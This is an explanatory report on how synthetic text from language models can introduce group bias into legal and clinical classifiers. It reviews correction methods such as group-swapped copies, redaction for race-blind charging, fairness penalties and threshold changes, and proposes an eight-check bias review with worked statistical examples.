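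This is a reason for legal developers to use augmentation, but it is hardly evidence about fairness. Enguehard and colleagues compared their system's judgments of commercial contracts with those of lawyers. A tool that sorts asylum appeals or predicts criminal verdicts raises questions about nationality, race and sex that rarely arise when a company checks its payment terms.

Jeong and Lee's work on guilty verdicts is more relevant because it suggests that synthetic acquittals can badly distort a legal classifier's predictions. Their experiment did not address whether the distortion is greater for some groups of defendants than for others.

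If a developer asks an LLM for 1,000 rejected asylum claims without specifying nationalities, the LLM may give most of the applicants the same few nationalities, much as Llama 2-13B made nearly all of its hypertension patients men. A classifier trained on these claims could learn to treat those nationalities as a sign of a weak claim. Specifying the nationalities would correct the imbalance, but the LLM might still write less credible stories for applicants of some nationalities.

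Researchers could test whether classifiers inherit bias from synthetic data by training them on the human rights cases in FairLex, with and without added synthetic cases, and comparing them on later judgments. But the groups that most need extra examples also have the fewest real cases for testing, so only a large change in their error rates would be distinguishable from chance.

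## Whether bias can be corrected once it is found

A developer who finds that a classifier treats groups unequally can try to correct it in four main ways. The developer can add copies of real texts, edited so that the person belongs to a different group, or have a generator write more examples about a group with few records. The developer can also mask the words that reveal group membership, or leave the texts alone and change the training procedure or the decision threshold. Reviewing data before training would be less necessary if any of these methods worked reliably and with little effort. Researchers have tested most of them only on benchmarks. The main exception is a form of masking that prosecutors in California now use on real cases.

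### Group-swapped copies

Counterfactual data augmentation adds copies of the training examples with a trait such as sex swapped. If every medical note has a copy with the patient's sex swapped and the label unchanged, sex no longer predicts the label in the training data, so the classifier gains nothing by using it.

This works only if the label is also right for the copy. In an invented legal text, police question Ahmed, aged 15, for two hours without a parent, although the law requires one for suspects under 18. In an invented medical text, Ms Reed, aged 45, has been tired for a month and has a haemoglobin level of 12.5 grams per decilitre.

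| Change to the text | Label | Is the label right for the copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmed becomes Adam | Rule broken | Yes |
| Age 15 becomes 35 | Rule broken | No, the rule protects only minors |
| Ms Reed becomes Mr Reed | Patient reports fatigue | Yes |
| Ms Reed becomes Mr Reed | No anaemia | No, the usual cut-off is 12 for women and 13 for men |

The anaemia error is the hardest to catch because the copy reads naturally. A reviewer checking for impossible cases, such as pregnant men, would pass it, and a classifier trained on many such copies would miss mild anaemia in men. Sex can also matter in criminal cases, such as when a prosecutor has to judge whether a fight was mutual.

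The original label may also be wrong, and swapping does not correct it. Suppose doctors miss 30% of heart attacks in women and 10% in men, and the hospital's records cover equal numbers of heart attacks in women and men. After swapping, every case appears once as a woman and once as a man with the same recorded diagnosis, so 20% of the heart attacks in each group are labelled "no heart attack". The classifier would learn to treat the sexes alike, partly by missing more heart attacks in men. If three quarters of the patients were men, the shared rate would be 15%, because the larger group has more influence on the result.

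Karri and Mallireddy tried to improve on mechanical swaps by having GPT-4 rewrite each sentence for the other sex. The sentences came from Winogender, a benchmark of short texts about people in various occupations. Their classifier had to decide whether a sentence mentioned "cash".

| Training data | Accuracy, all | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 96.7% | 98.6% | 91.3% | 7.2 points |
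| With mechanical swaps | 95.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% | 0.7 points |
| With GPT-4 rewrites | 99.1% | 98.1% | 100% | 1.9 points |

Karri and Mallireddy conclude that the rewrites reduce bias without reducing accuracy. However, the three classifiers were probably tested on different sentences. The published accuracies imply that about three quarters of the sentences in the first test were about men, but only about half of those in the last. The researchers seem to have split each dataset into training and test sentences after adding the copies. If so, the training data could have contained sentences nearly identical to those in the test, which would make the test easier.

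The task is also much simpler than a legal or medical judgment, since searching for the word "cash" would classify every sentence correctly. The experiment measured a gap on a benchmark and involved no real decisions.

The paper's examples suggest that medical text would be harder to correct. In one, an obstetrician tells a patient to avoid heavy lifting in the third trimester. A mechanical swap makes the patient a man. GPT-4's version avoids that mistake by keeping the patient a woman, but it therefore provides no male counterpart. In another, bridesmaids zip up a wedding dress, and GPT-4's version has groomsmen fastening a tie. That change is harmless in a sentence about a wedding, but a similar change to a clinical note would alter the evidence for the diagnosis.

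Karri and Mallireddy require human review for health and legal texts. They also propose an automatic check that passes a rewrite only if a second classifier assigns it the original label with at least 75% confidence. If that classifier were trained on the same biased records, it might reject the rewrites that contradict its bias.

### New examples for a small group

Swapped copies reuse real cases, while targeted generation creates new ones. The developer picks a combination of group and label that is rare in the records and uses a generator to write cases of that kind. Adding only positive cases can create a false link between the group and the label. In the earlier example of 10,000 hospital stays, 580 would be by Black patients, about 17 of them with opioid use disorder. If a generator adds 283 positive notes about Black patients, the group will have 300 positive notes out of 863, or 35%,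 while the rate for everyone else is still 3%. The classifier could then learn to treat being Black as a sign of the disorder. To keep the group's rate at 3%, the developer would also need about 9,100 synthetic notes about Black patients without the disorder.

In *Style Transfer as Bias Mitigation*, Mankarious and Zirikly (2026) tried to correct a gender imbalance in CARMA, a collection of Arabic social media posts by people who reported a mental health condition and by a comparison group. CARMA has about three male authors for every female one, so they trained models to rewrite men's posts in a female style.

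The diffusion models started from random noise and turned it into text step by step, guided by the original post. They had no pre-training, which was meant to keep out the biases of LLMs. But they learned female style from examples written by GPT-4o, so an LLM's idea of how women write still shaped the output.

The researchers made five sets of 2,265 examples. One set changed only grammatical gender. The others used stronger adjectives, more personal phrasing, more politeness and hesitation, or more intense emotion. The output stayed close in meaning, with scores of about 0.93 to 0.95 on BERTScore, a similarity measure on which 1 is a perfect match. The wording varied much more, with scores from 9 to 57 on BLEU, which measures shared phrases on a scale to 100.

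These results concern only the quality of the rewriting. Mankarious and Zirikly did not train a mental health classifier on the new posts, so they did not measure a fairness gap or any effect on a decision. They also did not compare their method with a simpler one.

Some of the rewrites may also do harm. In the paper's examples, a day that was "a bit tiring" becomes "very tiring and exhausting", and "I felt pressure" becomes great pressure with evident tension. Severity is part of the evidence for depression. If a healthy man's post is rewritten as a healthy woman's post with more distress in it, a classifier will learn to discount distress in women. High similarity scores do little to rule this out, because the two versions share a topic and most of their meaning. Mankarious and Zirikly acknowledge that their categories may seem to reinforce stereotypes and describe them as an initial framework.

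Even in the set that was supposed to change only grammatical gender, posts shrank from 34 words to 26 on average, which suggests that GPT-4o also dropped content. A perfect rewrite would still describe a man's experiences, so depression after childbirth would remain as rare in the data as before.

### Masking: race-blind charging

A 2022 California law requires prosecutors to make a first decision about charges from a police report without explicit mentions of race, people's names or skin colour. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) evaluate bc2, the open-source program they built for this purpose. Prosecutors used it in at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

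The program converts the police report to plain text, and GPT-4.1 then finds the officer's narrative and replaces the cues with labels such as "Victim 3". It must remove the name "Will" but keep the verb, and remove "black" when it describes a person but not when it describes a car. The program also hides addresses, neighbourhoods, businesses, and hair and eye colour, which the law does not require. If the text has changed too much beyond the labels, the program rejects it and tries again.

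To look for missed cues, the researchers ran the program on 1,067 reports from 88 jurisdictions. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, checked the results, and the researchers used a sample of human labels to correct for its errors. At least one cue that the law bans remained in 3.3% of the narratives. The figure was 6.7% when locations were also counted, down from 30.0% for the program's first version, which often missed abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man. The researchers found and fixed such errors using the same reports, so the rate on new reports may be somewhat higher.

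#### How proxies survive redaction

Removing every banned word does not hide race completely. Walia and colleagues had an LLM score 1,445 narratives for many kinds of clue, including clothing, vehicles, jobs and way of speaking. They used those scores to predict whether the arrested person was non-White. The table shows how often the prediction ranked a non-White arrestee above a White one from the same county. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

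| Information available | Within-county AUC |
|---|---|
| Full narrative | 0.821 |
| After the redaction required by law | 0.702 |
| After the program's wider redaction | 0.627 |
| County demographics, alleged offences and basic features of the text | 0.529 |

The wider redaction removes (0.702 − 0.627) / (0.702 − 0.529), or about 43%, of the signal that the law leaves in place. About a third of the original signal remains. The researchers deleted whole categories of clue from the prediction model instead of giving it redacted text, so these figures assume flawless redaction, and mistakes in practice would reveal more.

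Some proxies for race remain because prosecutors need them. The alleged offence correlates with race, but prosecutors cannot decide on charges without knowing the offence. Walia and colleagues would also leave a victim's quoted words in African American English, because changing a quotation alters the evidence. Yet in an experiment by Hofmann and colleagues, dialect alone made language models' judgments harsher. Prosecutors also know the county, and if most people arrested there belong to one racial group, they may assume that the next person arrested does too.

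A classifier trained on masked text may use clues too weak for a person to notice. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier pilot in which a member of the research team read redacted reports and tried to tell which involved a Black suspect. The reader achieved an AUC of 0.65 when judging reports one at a time and 0.70 when comparing pairs. A trained model reached 0.75, compared with 0.63 for a model given only the alleged crime.

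Medical notes also contain proxies that no list of banned words would cover. *Bias in vital signs* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. A hospital can't mask blood pressure in a note used to predict heart failure, because the prediction depends on it.

Masking may also be unnecessary where a classifier makes little use of such clues. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* examines a classifier that uses pathology reports to identify where a cancer started. The researchers removed the few internal features the classifier shared with a model trained to predict race. Macro-F1 changed by at most 1.1 points for White, Black and Asian patients, but results for smaller groups varied too much to interpret.

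#### Whether masking changes decisions

The pilot is the best published evidence on real charging decisions. Prosecutors in a large US county read a redacted report and recorded a provisional decision. A day or two later they saw the full file, including any photos and video, and made the final decision. If they changed their minds, they had to explain why.

| Suspects | Charged after a race-blind review | Charged without one |
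|---|---|---|
| Black | 52% | 56% |
| Hispanic | 68% | 51% |
| White | 55% | 49% |
| All | 57% | 52% |

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues describe the differences as generally small, though the 17-point difference for Hispanic suspects is hard to call small. But supervisors could reassign cases and prosecutors could skip the blind review, so the cases with and without blind review may not be similar. After adjustment for the charges, the suspect's record, the prosecutor and other factors, no difference was statistically significant. The odds of being charged were 0.9 times as high with a blind review, but the 95% interval, from 0.6 to 1.4, includes substantial effects in either direction.

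An improvement would also have been hard to detect at this office, because the researchers had found little evidence of unequal treatment in its earlier decisions. Race could still influence the final decision, because the prosecutor had seen everything by then. Prosecutors changed their provisional decision in about a third of the 416 cases, dismissing 95 they had planned to charge and charging 49 they had planned to dismiss. New evidence would explain many of these changes, but the published counts do not show whether prosecutors changed their minds more often for one group.

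A larger trial should give a better answer. Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023), in *Blind Justice*, registered a plan to assign about 49,000 cases at random to blind or ordinary review at five sites. They assumed that prosecutors charged Black and Hispanic arrestees 2.75 percentage points more often than others, and that blind review would remove 90% of the gap. Under these assumptions, the trial would detect the effect about 81% of the time. The pilot, with its few hundred blind reviews, was unlikely to detect it. They also planned to check whether hiding names and neighbourhoods makes prosecutors harsher towards everyone. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that they had recently concluded a randomised trial of race-blind charging, but did not report its results.

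Hiding race could even widen a racial gap. *Justice without Sight* cites Hannah Shaffer's argument, based on research on 336,000 North Carolina cases, that some prosecutors consciously use their discretion to reduce racial disparities. They could not do so in a blind review. Masking race also makes disparities harder to measure unless someone keeps the group labels elsewhere. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* sensibly suggests using race to audit a model but not to make its predictions.

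### Changing the training

Developers can also leave the texts as they are and penalise unequal errors during training. In a simple version, the algorithm minimises

average error + λ × gap between the groups' error rates

where λ sets the importance of equality. Suppose one model is wrong about 10% of group A and 20% of group B, and the groups are the same size. Another is wrong about 22% of both. With λ = 0.5, the models score 20 and 22, so training prefers the first. With λ = 1, they score 25 and 22, and training prefers the second model, although it is worse for both groups. Something similar happened with Swiss court cases, where a smaller disparity came with lower scores for every area of law.

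Abulibdeh, Lin and colleagues tested a penalty of this kind on real clinical notes in a study published in *Communications Medicine* in February 2026. The models had to predict a patient's race from the notes, according to *Building Fairer AI for Health Care*, a summary by UHN, the Canadian hospital network where Abulibdeh works. A hospital might want such predictions because records often lack the patient's race, and without it the hospital can't check whether it treats groups equally.

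Errors in such a model would distort the check. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 Black and 9,000 White patients, and its doctors miss an illness in 20% of the Black patients and 10% of the White patients. If the model labels 40% of the Black patients as White and 5% of the White patients as Black, the measured miss rates are 15.7% for Black patients and 10.4% for White patients. The gap appears to be about 5 percentage points instead of 10.

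The researchers compared several transformers, the type of model behind BERT and today's LLMs, with a hierarchical convolutional network, which preserves the structure of a patient's file. The convolutional network was more accurate and fairer. In *Why fairness in clinical language models is an alignment problem*, one of the researchers writes that the penalty substantially narrowed the gaps between racial groups for some transformers, particularly those with severe disparities at the start. In others, it reduced overall performance or made the model unstable. Even where the main gaps narrowed, differences remained between groups of patients defined by race, sex and age together.

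Unequal numbers of patients did not fully explain the remaining gaps. A penalty can give a group's notes more weight, but it can't supply information that clinicians never recorded. The study tested how well models identify race and did not examine whether any patient received different care.

The choice of model made a clear difference, so a developer would benefit from testing several models before adding a penalty to any of them.

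### Moving the threshold

The easiest correction is to adjust the decision threshold and leave the trained model unchanged. Suppose 200 of 1,000 women and 200 of 1,000 men return to hospital, and at a threshold of 0.25 the classifier identifies 80% of the returning men but only 65% of the returning women. The hospital could lower the threshold for women to identify more of those who return.

| Threshold for women | Returning women found | Unnecessary calls to women | Flags that are correct |
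|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 130 (65%) | 70 | 65% |
| 0.18 | 160 (80%) | 140 | 53% |

Thirty more women who need help get a call, but 70 others are called unnecessarily. Most hospitals would probably accept that, but the same trade-off would be much harder to justify if a flag meant detention before trial.

Separate thresholds require the hospital to know each patient's group, and Xue and colleagues' work on gender-expansive patients showed how difficult that can be. Separate thresholds also can't improve how the classifier ranks people. If it gives many women who return lower scores than women who stay well, lowering the threshold to find more of the women who return will also flag many who stay well.

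Another technique, equalized-odds post-processing, randomly changes some of the finished model's decisions until the groups' error rates match. In the example, the hospital could bring the men's rate down to 65% by ignoring about one in five of their flags. This would make the rates equal, but it would deny calls to 30 men who need them without helping any women. It would also treat men with identical notes differently at random, which would be hard to defend in court.

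*Exploring Text Specific and Blackbox Fairness Algorithms in Multimodal Clinical NLP* (2020) compared this technique with one that removes bias from the numerical representations of words in clinical text. The word-based method did not aim to equalise error rates, but the researchers found it could achieve a good balance between performance and fairness. They used older language technology, so the result may not carry over to current models.

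A threshold chosen on last year's patients may also stop fitting when the patients or the style of the notes change. The hospital would then have to measure the gap between groups again, using enough recent cases from each to tell a real difference from chance.

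## What a bias review of synthetic training data should check

A bias review should catch faulty synthetic notes before training, because corrections to a trained classifier often fail. No published standard prescribes the whole procedure, but eight checks follow from the ways synthetic text goes wrong.

| Check | Purpose | Measure | Sign of failure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Trace each note to its origin | Share of notes with a known generator, prompt, seed record and filter | Notes that nobody can trace | Remove or regenerate them |
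| Group counts | Represent the people the classifier will serve | Each group's share, compared with a reference population | A share outside the agreed limit | Add or remove notes |
| Label rates | Avoid a false link between group and outcome | Rate of each label within each group, compared with verified real rates | A gap that the real rates do not have | Correct the rates group by group |
| Wording | Find stereotypes | Frequency of chosen terms by group, among notes with the same label | More doubt or blame for one group | Change the prompt and regenerate |
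| Label validity | Check that labels fit the text | Disagreement with blinded experts, by group | More errors for one group, or errors in one direction | Relabel or regenerate |
| Facts | Preserve the evidence | Facts lost and invented per note, by group | One group loses more of the decisive facts | Rewrite from the source |
| Proxies and intersections | Find hidden group signals | How well a model can guess the group; label rates in combined groups | The group is easier to guess than in real notes | Remove the cue or regenerate |
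| Overlap | Keep the final test independent | Test patients among the seed records; near-copies of test notes | Any overlap | Remove the notes and their copies |

### Provenance and documentation

A reviewer first needs to know which model and version wrote each note, what the prompt was, which real record (the seed record) the model imitated or reworded, if any, and which filters removed other notes. Filters are easy to forget because they leave no trace in the finished dataset. If an automatic quality check rejects 10% of the notes about one group and 40% of those about another, a reviewer can find this out only from a log of the rejected notes.

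A single synthetic note can pass through many steps. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at NHS England created 70 fictional patients, with 20 to 50 hospital notes each, without using real records. Software called Synthea UK supplies basic details such as age and gender, and a hand-picked table supplies a reason for admission suited to the patient's sex and age. GPT-4o then writes the medical history, a timeline of the hospital stay and a note for each event. Another prompt checks each note against the timeline and can change the note, and a last stage can add abbreviations and typing errors.

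At first, GPT-4o gave almost every patient a penicillin allergy. The team now randomly samples allergies at their national rates and puts them in the prompt. A reviewer who knew only that GPT-4o wrote the notes could not have told which step to fix.

The pipeline also gives each invented staff member a random writing style, such as bullet points or very short notes, but the team still lists tracking that style as a future improvement. With only 70 patients, the staff who write very short notes could by chance have treated mostly women. Without a record of the styles, a reviewer would struggle to separate the effect of style from that of sex.

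Several documentation standards cover part of this. In 2021 Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet describing its purpose, composition, collection, labelling and intended uses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that organisations should admit a training dataset to their registers only if it has one. For health data, Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, published the 29 STANDING Together recommendations after consulting more than 350 people from 58 countries. They ask whoever compiles a dataset to state whether any of it is synthetic, and why and how they produced that part. They also warn that synthetic data added to compensate for a group's under-representation can itself introduce bias.

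NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires authors to describe a dataset's limitations, likely biases and intended use in a machine-readable format called Croissant (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*). If the dataset is synthetic, they should also name the generator and its version, the prompting strategy and the seed data, according to the guidance in NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*. The same guidance covers reporting how closely the data resemble real data and whether models trained on them perform comparably to models trained on real data. Averages on either measure can hide a failure for a small group, so a bias review needs both measures broken down by group.

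The yes-or-no flag for synthetic content is not yet a standard term. MIT LCP, the laboratory behind the MIMIC hospital records, notes that version 1.0 of the vocabulary lacks one, so the lab's tool writes the flag under a private prefix. Software that reads only the standard terms could miss the flag.

*From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) cites research showing that documents of this kind are often inconsistent or incomplete. A reviewer can test them by picking 50 notes at random and asking the developer for the prompt and seed record used to generate each one. If the developer can produce both for all 50, probably less than 6% of the dataset is untraceable.

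### Group counts and label rates

The reviewer should compare group counts with the population on which the classifier will run. For a hospital tool, that usually means the hospital's own patients, whose demographic mix may differ considerably from the country's. A developer may have good reason to over-represent a small group, but should record the intended share and the reason before generating any data. The reviewer should count seed records as well as notes, because a thousand notes may be generated from only a few patients' records.

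Synthetic training data can contain the same number of records for each group and still have labels that are skewed between groups. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 discharge notes for each of two groups. It labels 30% of group A's notes and 15% of group B's "high risk", although the hospital has verified that 20% of patients in each group return within 30 days. The developer then adds 1,000 real notes per group, hoping to dilute the error.

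| "High risk" notes | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | 15 points |
| Real | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | none |
| Mixed | 500 of 2,000 (25%) | 350 of 2,000 (17.5%) | 7.5 points |

The remaining gap equals the gap in the synthetic data multiplied by the synthetic share of all the data. The developer would need 14,000 real notes per group to reduce it to one point, and a hospital with that many would have little need for synthetic notes.

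The synthetic notes are easier to correct. Removing 125 high-risk notes from group A leaves 175 high-risk notes out of 875, and removing 250 low-risk notes from group B leaves 150 out of 750, so the high-risk rate is exactly 20% in both groups. Removing notes does not fix the problem if the remaining notes about group A also describe sicker patients than the real notes do.

The synthetic rates should be equal here only because the real rates are equal. If the real rates differed, the synthetic rates should differ in the same way.

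### How many cases a comparison needs

A reviewer has to distinguish such gaps from chance. The number of cases needed in each group to compare two proportions, p₁ and p₂, is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value of z₁ depends on the significance level, the chance of a false alarm when no difference exists. It is 1.96 for the usual 5%. The value of z₂ depends on the power, the chance of detecting a difference that does exist, and is 0.84 for 80%. For rates of 17.5% and 22.5%, a difference of 5 points around 20%, this gives

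n = 2.8² × (0.144 + 0.174) / 0.05² ≈ 1,000

| Difference around a rate of 20% | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|
| 2 points | about 6,300 |
| 5 points | about 1,000 |
| 10 points | about 250 |
| 20 points | about 60 |

A generator can write 1,000 notes on any group, so the synthetic sample in a comparison is rarely too small, but the real sample often is. If the verified rate of 20% for group B comes from 100 patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 28%.

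Measuring true positive rates requires a larger sample, because only people who have the condition count. At a base rate of 20%, each group needs 5,000 patients to include 1,000 with the condition. The earlier example of 10,000 hospital stays included only about 17 Black patients with opioid use disorder, which is far too few.

Adding cases from the majority group makes it only a little easier to detect a difference between groups. With 100 cases in each group and rates around 20%, the smallest difference a reviewer could reliably detect is about 16 percentage points. Increasing the majority group to 10,000 cases lowers this only to about 11 points.

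Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calls this the "no-power" zone, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates how extreme a group's results must be, at each group size, before a test can detect unfairness. For example, if a classifier flags 20% of all patients but nobody in a group of 13, the difference could still be due to chance, since the probability of that result is 0.8¹³, or 5.5%. If it flags 3% of all patients, flagging nobody in a group of 98 could also be due to chance.

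Auditors therefore often set a minimum group size. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares selection rates only for groups with at least 100 test records, and error rates only for those that also have at least 30 positive and 30 negative cases. These minimums exclude the least reliable figures, but the remaining ones can still be imprecise. In the paper's diabetes data, the smallest groups that qualified had 43 and 31 readmissions. With so few cases and true positive rates of around 80%, the two groups' rates would have to differ by about 26 percentage points for a reviewer to detect the difference reliably.

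When a group is too small to assess, the reviewer can pool data from several years or hospitals. If that is impossible, the review should record the group as "not assessed" rather than as a pass.

### Wording and stereotypes

To look for stereotypes, a reviewer compares how often terms such as "poor historian" or "insists" appear in notes about each group. The terms can come from research on real records. The reviewer should compare notes that have the same label, because notes about high-risk patients contain more bad news whatever the group.

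A reviewer should compare synthetic notes with real ones, but a close match does not show that the synthetic notes are unbiased. Clinicians at Johns Hopkins expressed more doubt about Black patients, so synthetic notes that matched their wording would reproduce the same prejudice. The reviewer should therefore also check whether the synthetic notes express more doubt about some groups of patients than others.

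A more direct test is to change the patient's group before generating the note. For example, the developer can generate notes for a man and a woman with the same illness, age and test results. Each version needs several runs so that the reviewer can distinguish the effect of the patient's sex from random variation between runs.

The NHS pipeline includes a related tool, which Poulett and colleagues describe as a notebook in which an LLM changes the patient's gender in finished notes, following a method by Rickman. Other LLMs then judge whether discharge summaries written from the male and female versions differ. Poulett and colleagues report no results. Because the gender is changed after GPT-4o has written the note, this tests the tool that summarises the notes, not the generator. If GPT-4o described women's pain as milder, the changed copy would still contain the mild description, now of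 a man's pain. To test the generator, the team would have to change the gender in the patient table and rerun the later stages.

### Labels checked by blinded experts

Synthetic patients have no real outcomes, so nobody can check whether a "high risk" label came true. Experts can judge only whether the label fits the note. They should read a random sample of notes from each group with the labels hidden, and with signs of the patient's group masked unless they are medically relevant. Mixing in real notes keeps the experts from knowing which notes are synthetic and shows how often they disagree with the labels on real ones.

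Their answers help to locate the fault in the worked example. If they rate only 20% of group A's synthetic notes as high risk, the notes are reasonable but the generator mislabelled some of them, and the developer can relabel those. If they agree with the generator's figure of 30%, the labels match the notes but the notes describe patients who are too ill, and the developer has to remove or regenerate some of them.

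Detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 15% takes about 140 notes per group, which is a few days' work for a small team. The direction of the errors also matters, because two groups can have ten wrong labels each, all overstating the risk in one group and all understating it in the other.

Alderman and colleagues also ask for a record of who chose the labels and how they assigned them, and for a warning about any label that depends on personal discretion or a stand-in measure such as cost.

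The NHS team plans three versions of its dataset, and clinicians will review the best one, "Gold". So far the team has released only "Silver", which clinicians have not reviewed. Clinicians commented on samples while the team was building the pipeline, but the problems listed concern realism, such as wordy notes and missing types of note, not differences between patient groups.

### Lost and invented facts

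For a reworded note, the reviewer lists the facts in the original and checks which ones the new version keeps. For a note written from a prompt, the reviewer uses the facts in the prompt instead. The reviewer then calculates the share of facts kept and the number of unsupported claims per note for each group. Facts that bear on the label should be counted separately, because losing "chest pain" does more damage than losing "lives with her daughter".

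Missing text can affect one group more than others even when its cause seems unrelated to group. In the NHS pipeline, GPT-4o often stopped writing before the end of a long hospital stay and offered to continue. The team added a prompt that detects this and requests the rest. Without it, patients with long stays, who are often older, would have had the least complete records.

An LLM also scores the notes from 1 to 5 on whether they are consistent with the timeline and include all vital information, and the team averages the scores over the whole dataset. If 90% of the notes scored 4.5 and the 10% about a minority scored 3.0, the average would still be 4.35. Poulett and colleagues mention that LLM judges can prefer longer answers, so the judge might also overrate the notes about a group if those notes are longer. A person should check a sample of notes from each group.

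### Proxies and intersections

To look for proxies, the reviewer removes explicit mentions of the group, trains a simple model to guess the group from the remaining text, and compares the result with that for real notes. If the model reaches an area under the curve of 0.65 on real notes and 0.90 on synthetic ones, the generator has added cues of its own, perhaps by giving most patients from one group the same job. The reviewer can identify the cues to remove from the words with the most weight in the model. A result near 0.50 on the synthetic notes would suggest that they lack differences that exist in real life.

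The reviewer should also check label rates in combined groups, since errors for Black women and Black men can cancel out in the totals. Counting labels in synthetic notes takes little effort, so the reviewer can check every combination. Tests on real people are harder because two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, which would take 40,000 real cases at 1,000 each. Comparing each combination with everyone else at the 5% level would also produce about two false alarms.

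Alderman and colleagues recommend choosing groups in advance, based on known or suspected differences in health outcomes and on advice from people with experience of them. They also want developers to explore other groups for unexpected problems. A gap found that way is a reason to test the group again on new data.

### Overlap with the test data

The developer should set aside the test patients before generating anything and use only the remaining patients' records as seeds. Otherwise the classifier may learn from a reworded copy of a note it will later be tested on. The reviewer checks the seed list for test patients, then searches the synthetic notes for long phrases shared with the test notes and for passages with nearly the same meaning.

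Overlap between training and test data is a fairness problem because it inflates test results most for the group that received the most synthetic notes. For example, a classifier might find 77% of returning patients in the majority and 65% in a minority. If 40% of the minority's test cases have a near-copy in the training data, and the classifier gets 95% of those right, its measured rate for the minority is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 65% = 77%. The test would then show no difference between the groups, although the 12-point gap would remain when the hospital used the classifier on new patients.

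### Training with and without the synthetic data

A dataset that passes all eight checks can still produce an unfair classifier, so the developer has to train one version on the real notes alone and another on the same real notes plus the synthetic ones. Both versions then classify real patients who were not in the training data, and the reviewer compares the two versions' errors for each group.

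We can calculate the expected effect in the worked example if we assume that the classifier can identify a patient's group and that the synthetic notes are realistic apart from their label rates. We also assume that the notes separate returning patients from others fairly well, with an area under the curve of about 0.86, and that the evidence follows a bell curve in each set of patients. A nurse calls everyone who scores above 0.25.

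| Training data | Returning patients found, A and B | Other patients called unnecessarily, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Real notes only | 71% and 71% | 17% and 17% |
| Real and synthetic, half each | 77% and 67% | 23% and 15% |
| Synthetic notes only | 82% and 63% | 28% and 12% |

The wrong label rates are enough to create a 10-point gap between groups in who gets help, even if the text contains no stereotypes. Confirming that gap would take about 310 returning patients per group, or about 1,550 real test notes per group if 20% of patients return.

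Because both versions classify the same patients, fewer cases are enough to show whether the synthetic data harmed a particular group. Suppose group B has 400 returning patients in the test. The version trained with synthetic data misses 24 patients that the other version finds, and finds only 8 that the other misses, a net loss of 4 percentage points. If the two results came from separate sets of 400 patients, that difference could easily be chance. But only the 32 patients on whom the versions disagree matter, and chance would produce a split as uneven as 24 to 8 less than 1% of the time.

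Training also involves random choices, which a number called the random seed determines. The developer should train each version with at least five seeds and generate the synthetic notes more than once, since a second batch from the same prompts may have different faults. If group B does worse in all five pairs of runs, the data are a more likely cause than chance in training. Repeating the runs doesn't add patients to the test set, though, so it can't make up for a small test group.

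When a bias review compares two versions of a classifier, they should differ only in their training data. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026), a classifier of chest scans was trained first on balanced synthetic scans and then on 1% of the real training scans. It outperformed one trained on all the real scans, on average and for the worst-served group. A further comparison showed that the gain came from the order of training, not the mix of data.

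The same study is evidence against the rule that the test must use real people. When the researchers tested the classifier on synthetic scans of minority patients, its performance ranked the groups in the same order as in a large real test (a rank correlation of 1.00). A small real test reached a correlation of only about 0.6. This is promising for groups with few real cases, but the researchers could confirm it only because they had the large real test, and they worked with images rather than text. If a text generator gave women milder symptoms of heart disease, the same mistake would appear in the training notes and the test notes, and the classifier would seem to do well. Synthetic test cases may help reviewers find problems, but reviewers should not approve a classifier because it does well on them.

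### When nobody recorded the group

These checks require knowing each patient's group. For synthetic notes, the developer can record the group when writing the prompt, but only if the design includes it. Poulett and colleagues list age, name and gender identity among the fields for each NHS patient, but not ethnicity. The names are random combinations of the most common first names and surnames in the UK, so names from small minorities are probably rare or absent. A reviewer could check that dataset for differences by sex and age, but would struggle to check it for differences by ethnicity.

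Alderman and colleagues prefer that real patients report their own characteristics. They ask dataset compilers to publish the proportions recorded as "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say". If the details could identify or endanger someone, the compilers can publish totals instead. A hospital could also let a separate team hold the group labels and return only error rates to the developer.

Guessing a patient's group from names or postcodes is risky because wrong guesses can shrink the measured gap between groups. The reviewer can instead calculate the lowest and highest possible rates. If 900 patients are known to be in group B and 180 of them return, the rate is 20%. If another 100 patients might be in the group and their outcomes are unknown, the true rate could be anywhere from 18% to 28%. When that range is wider than the agreed limit, collecting the missing information is more useful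 than further analysis.

### Who sets the limits and what blocks release

Statistics can't determine how large a gap is acceptable. Regulators and others told Alderman and colleagues that they found it hard to know what standard to set, and the recommendations contain no numerical limits. The people responsible for the decisions the classifier will influence are best placed to set the limits, together with people from the affected groups. These would be clinicians and patients in a hospital, or judges and the parties' lawyers in a court. The developer can advise on what is feasible but has an interest in a generous limit. Everyone should agree on the limits before seeing any results.

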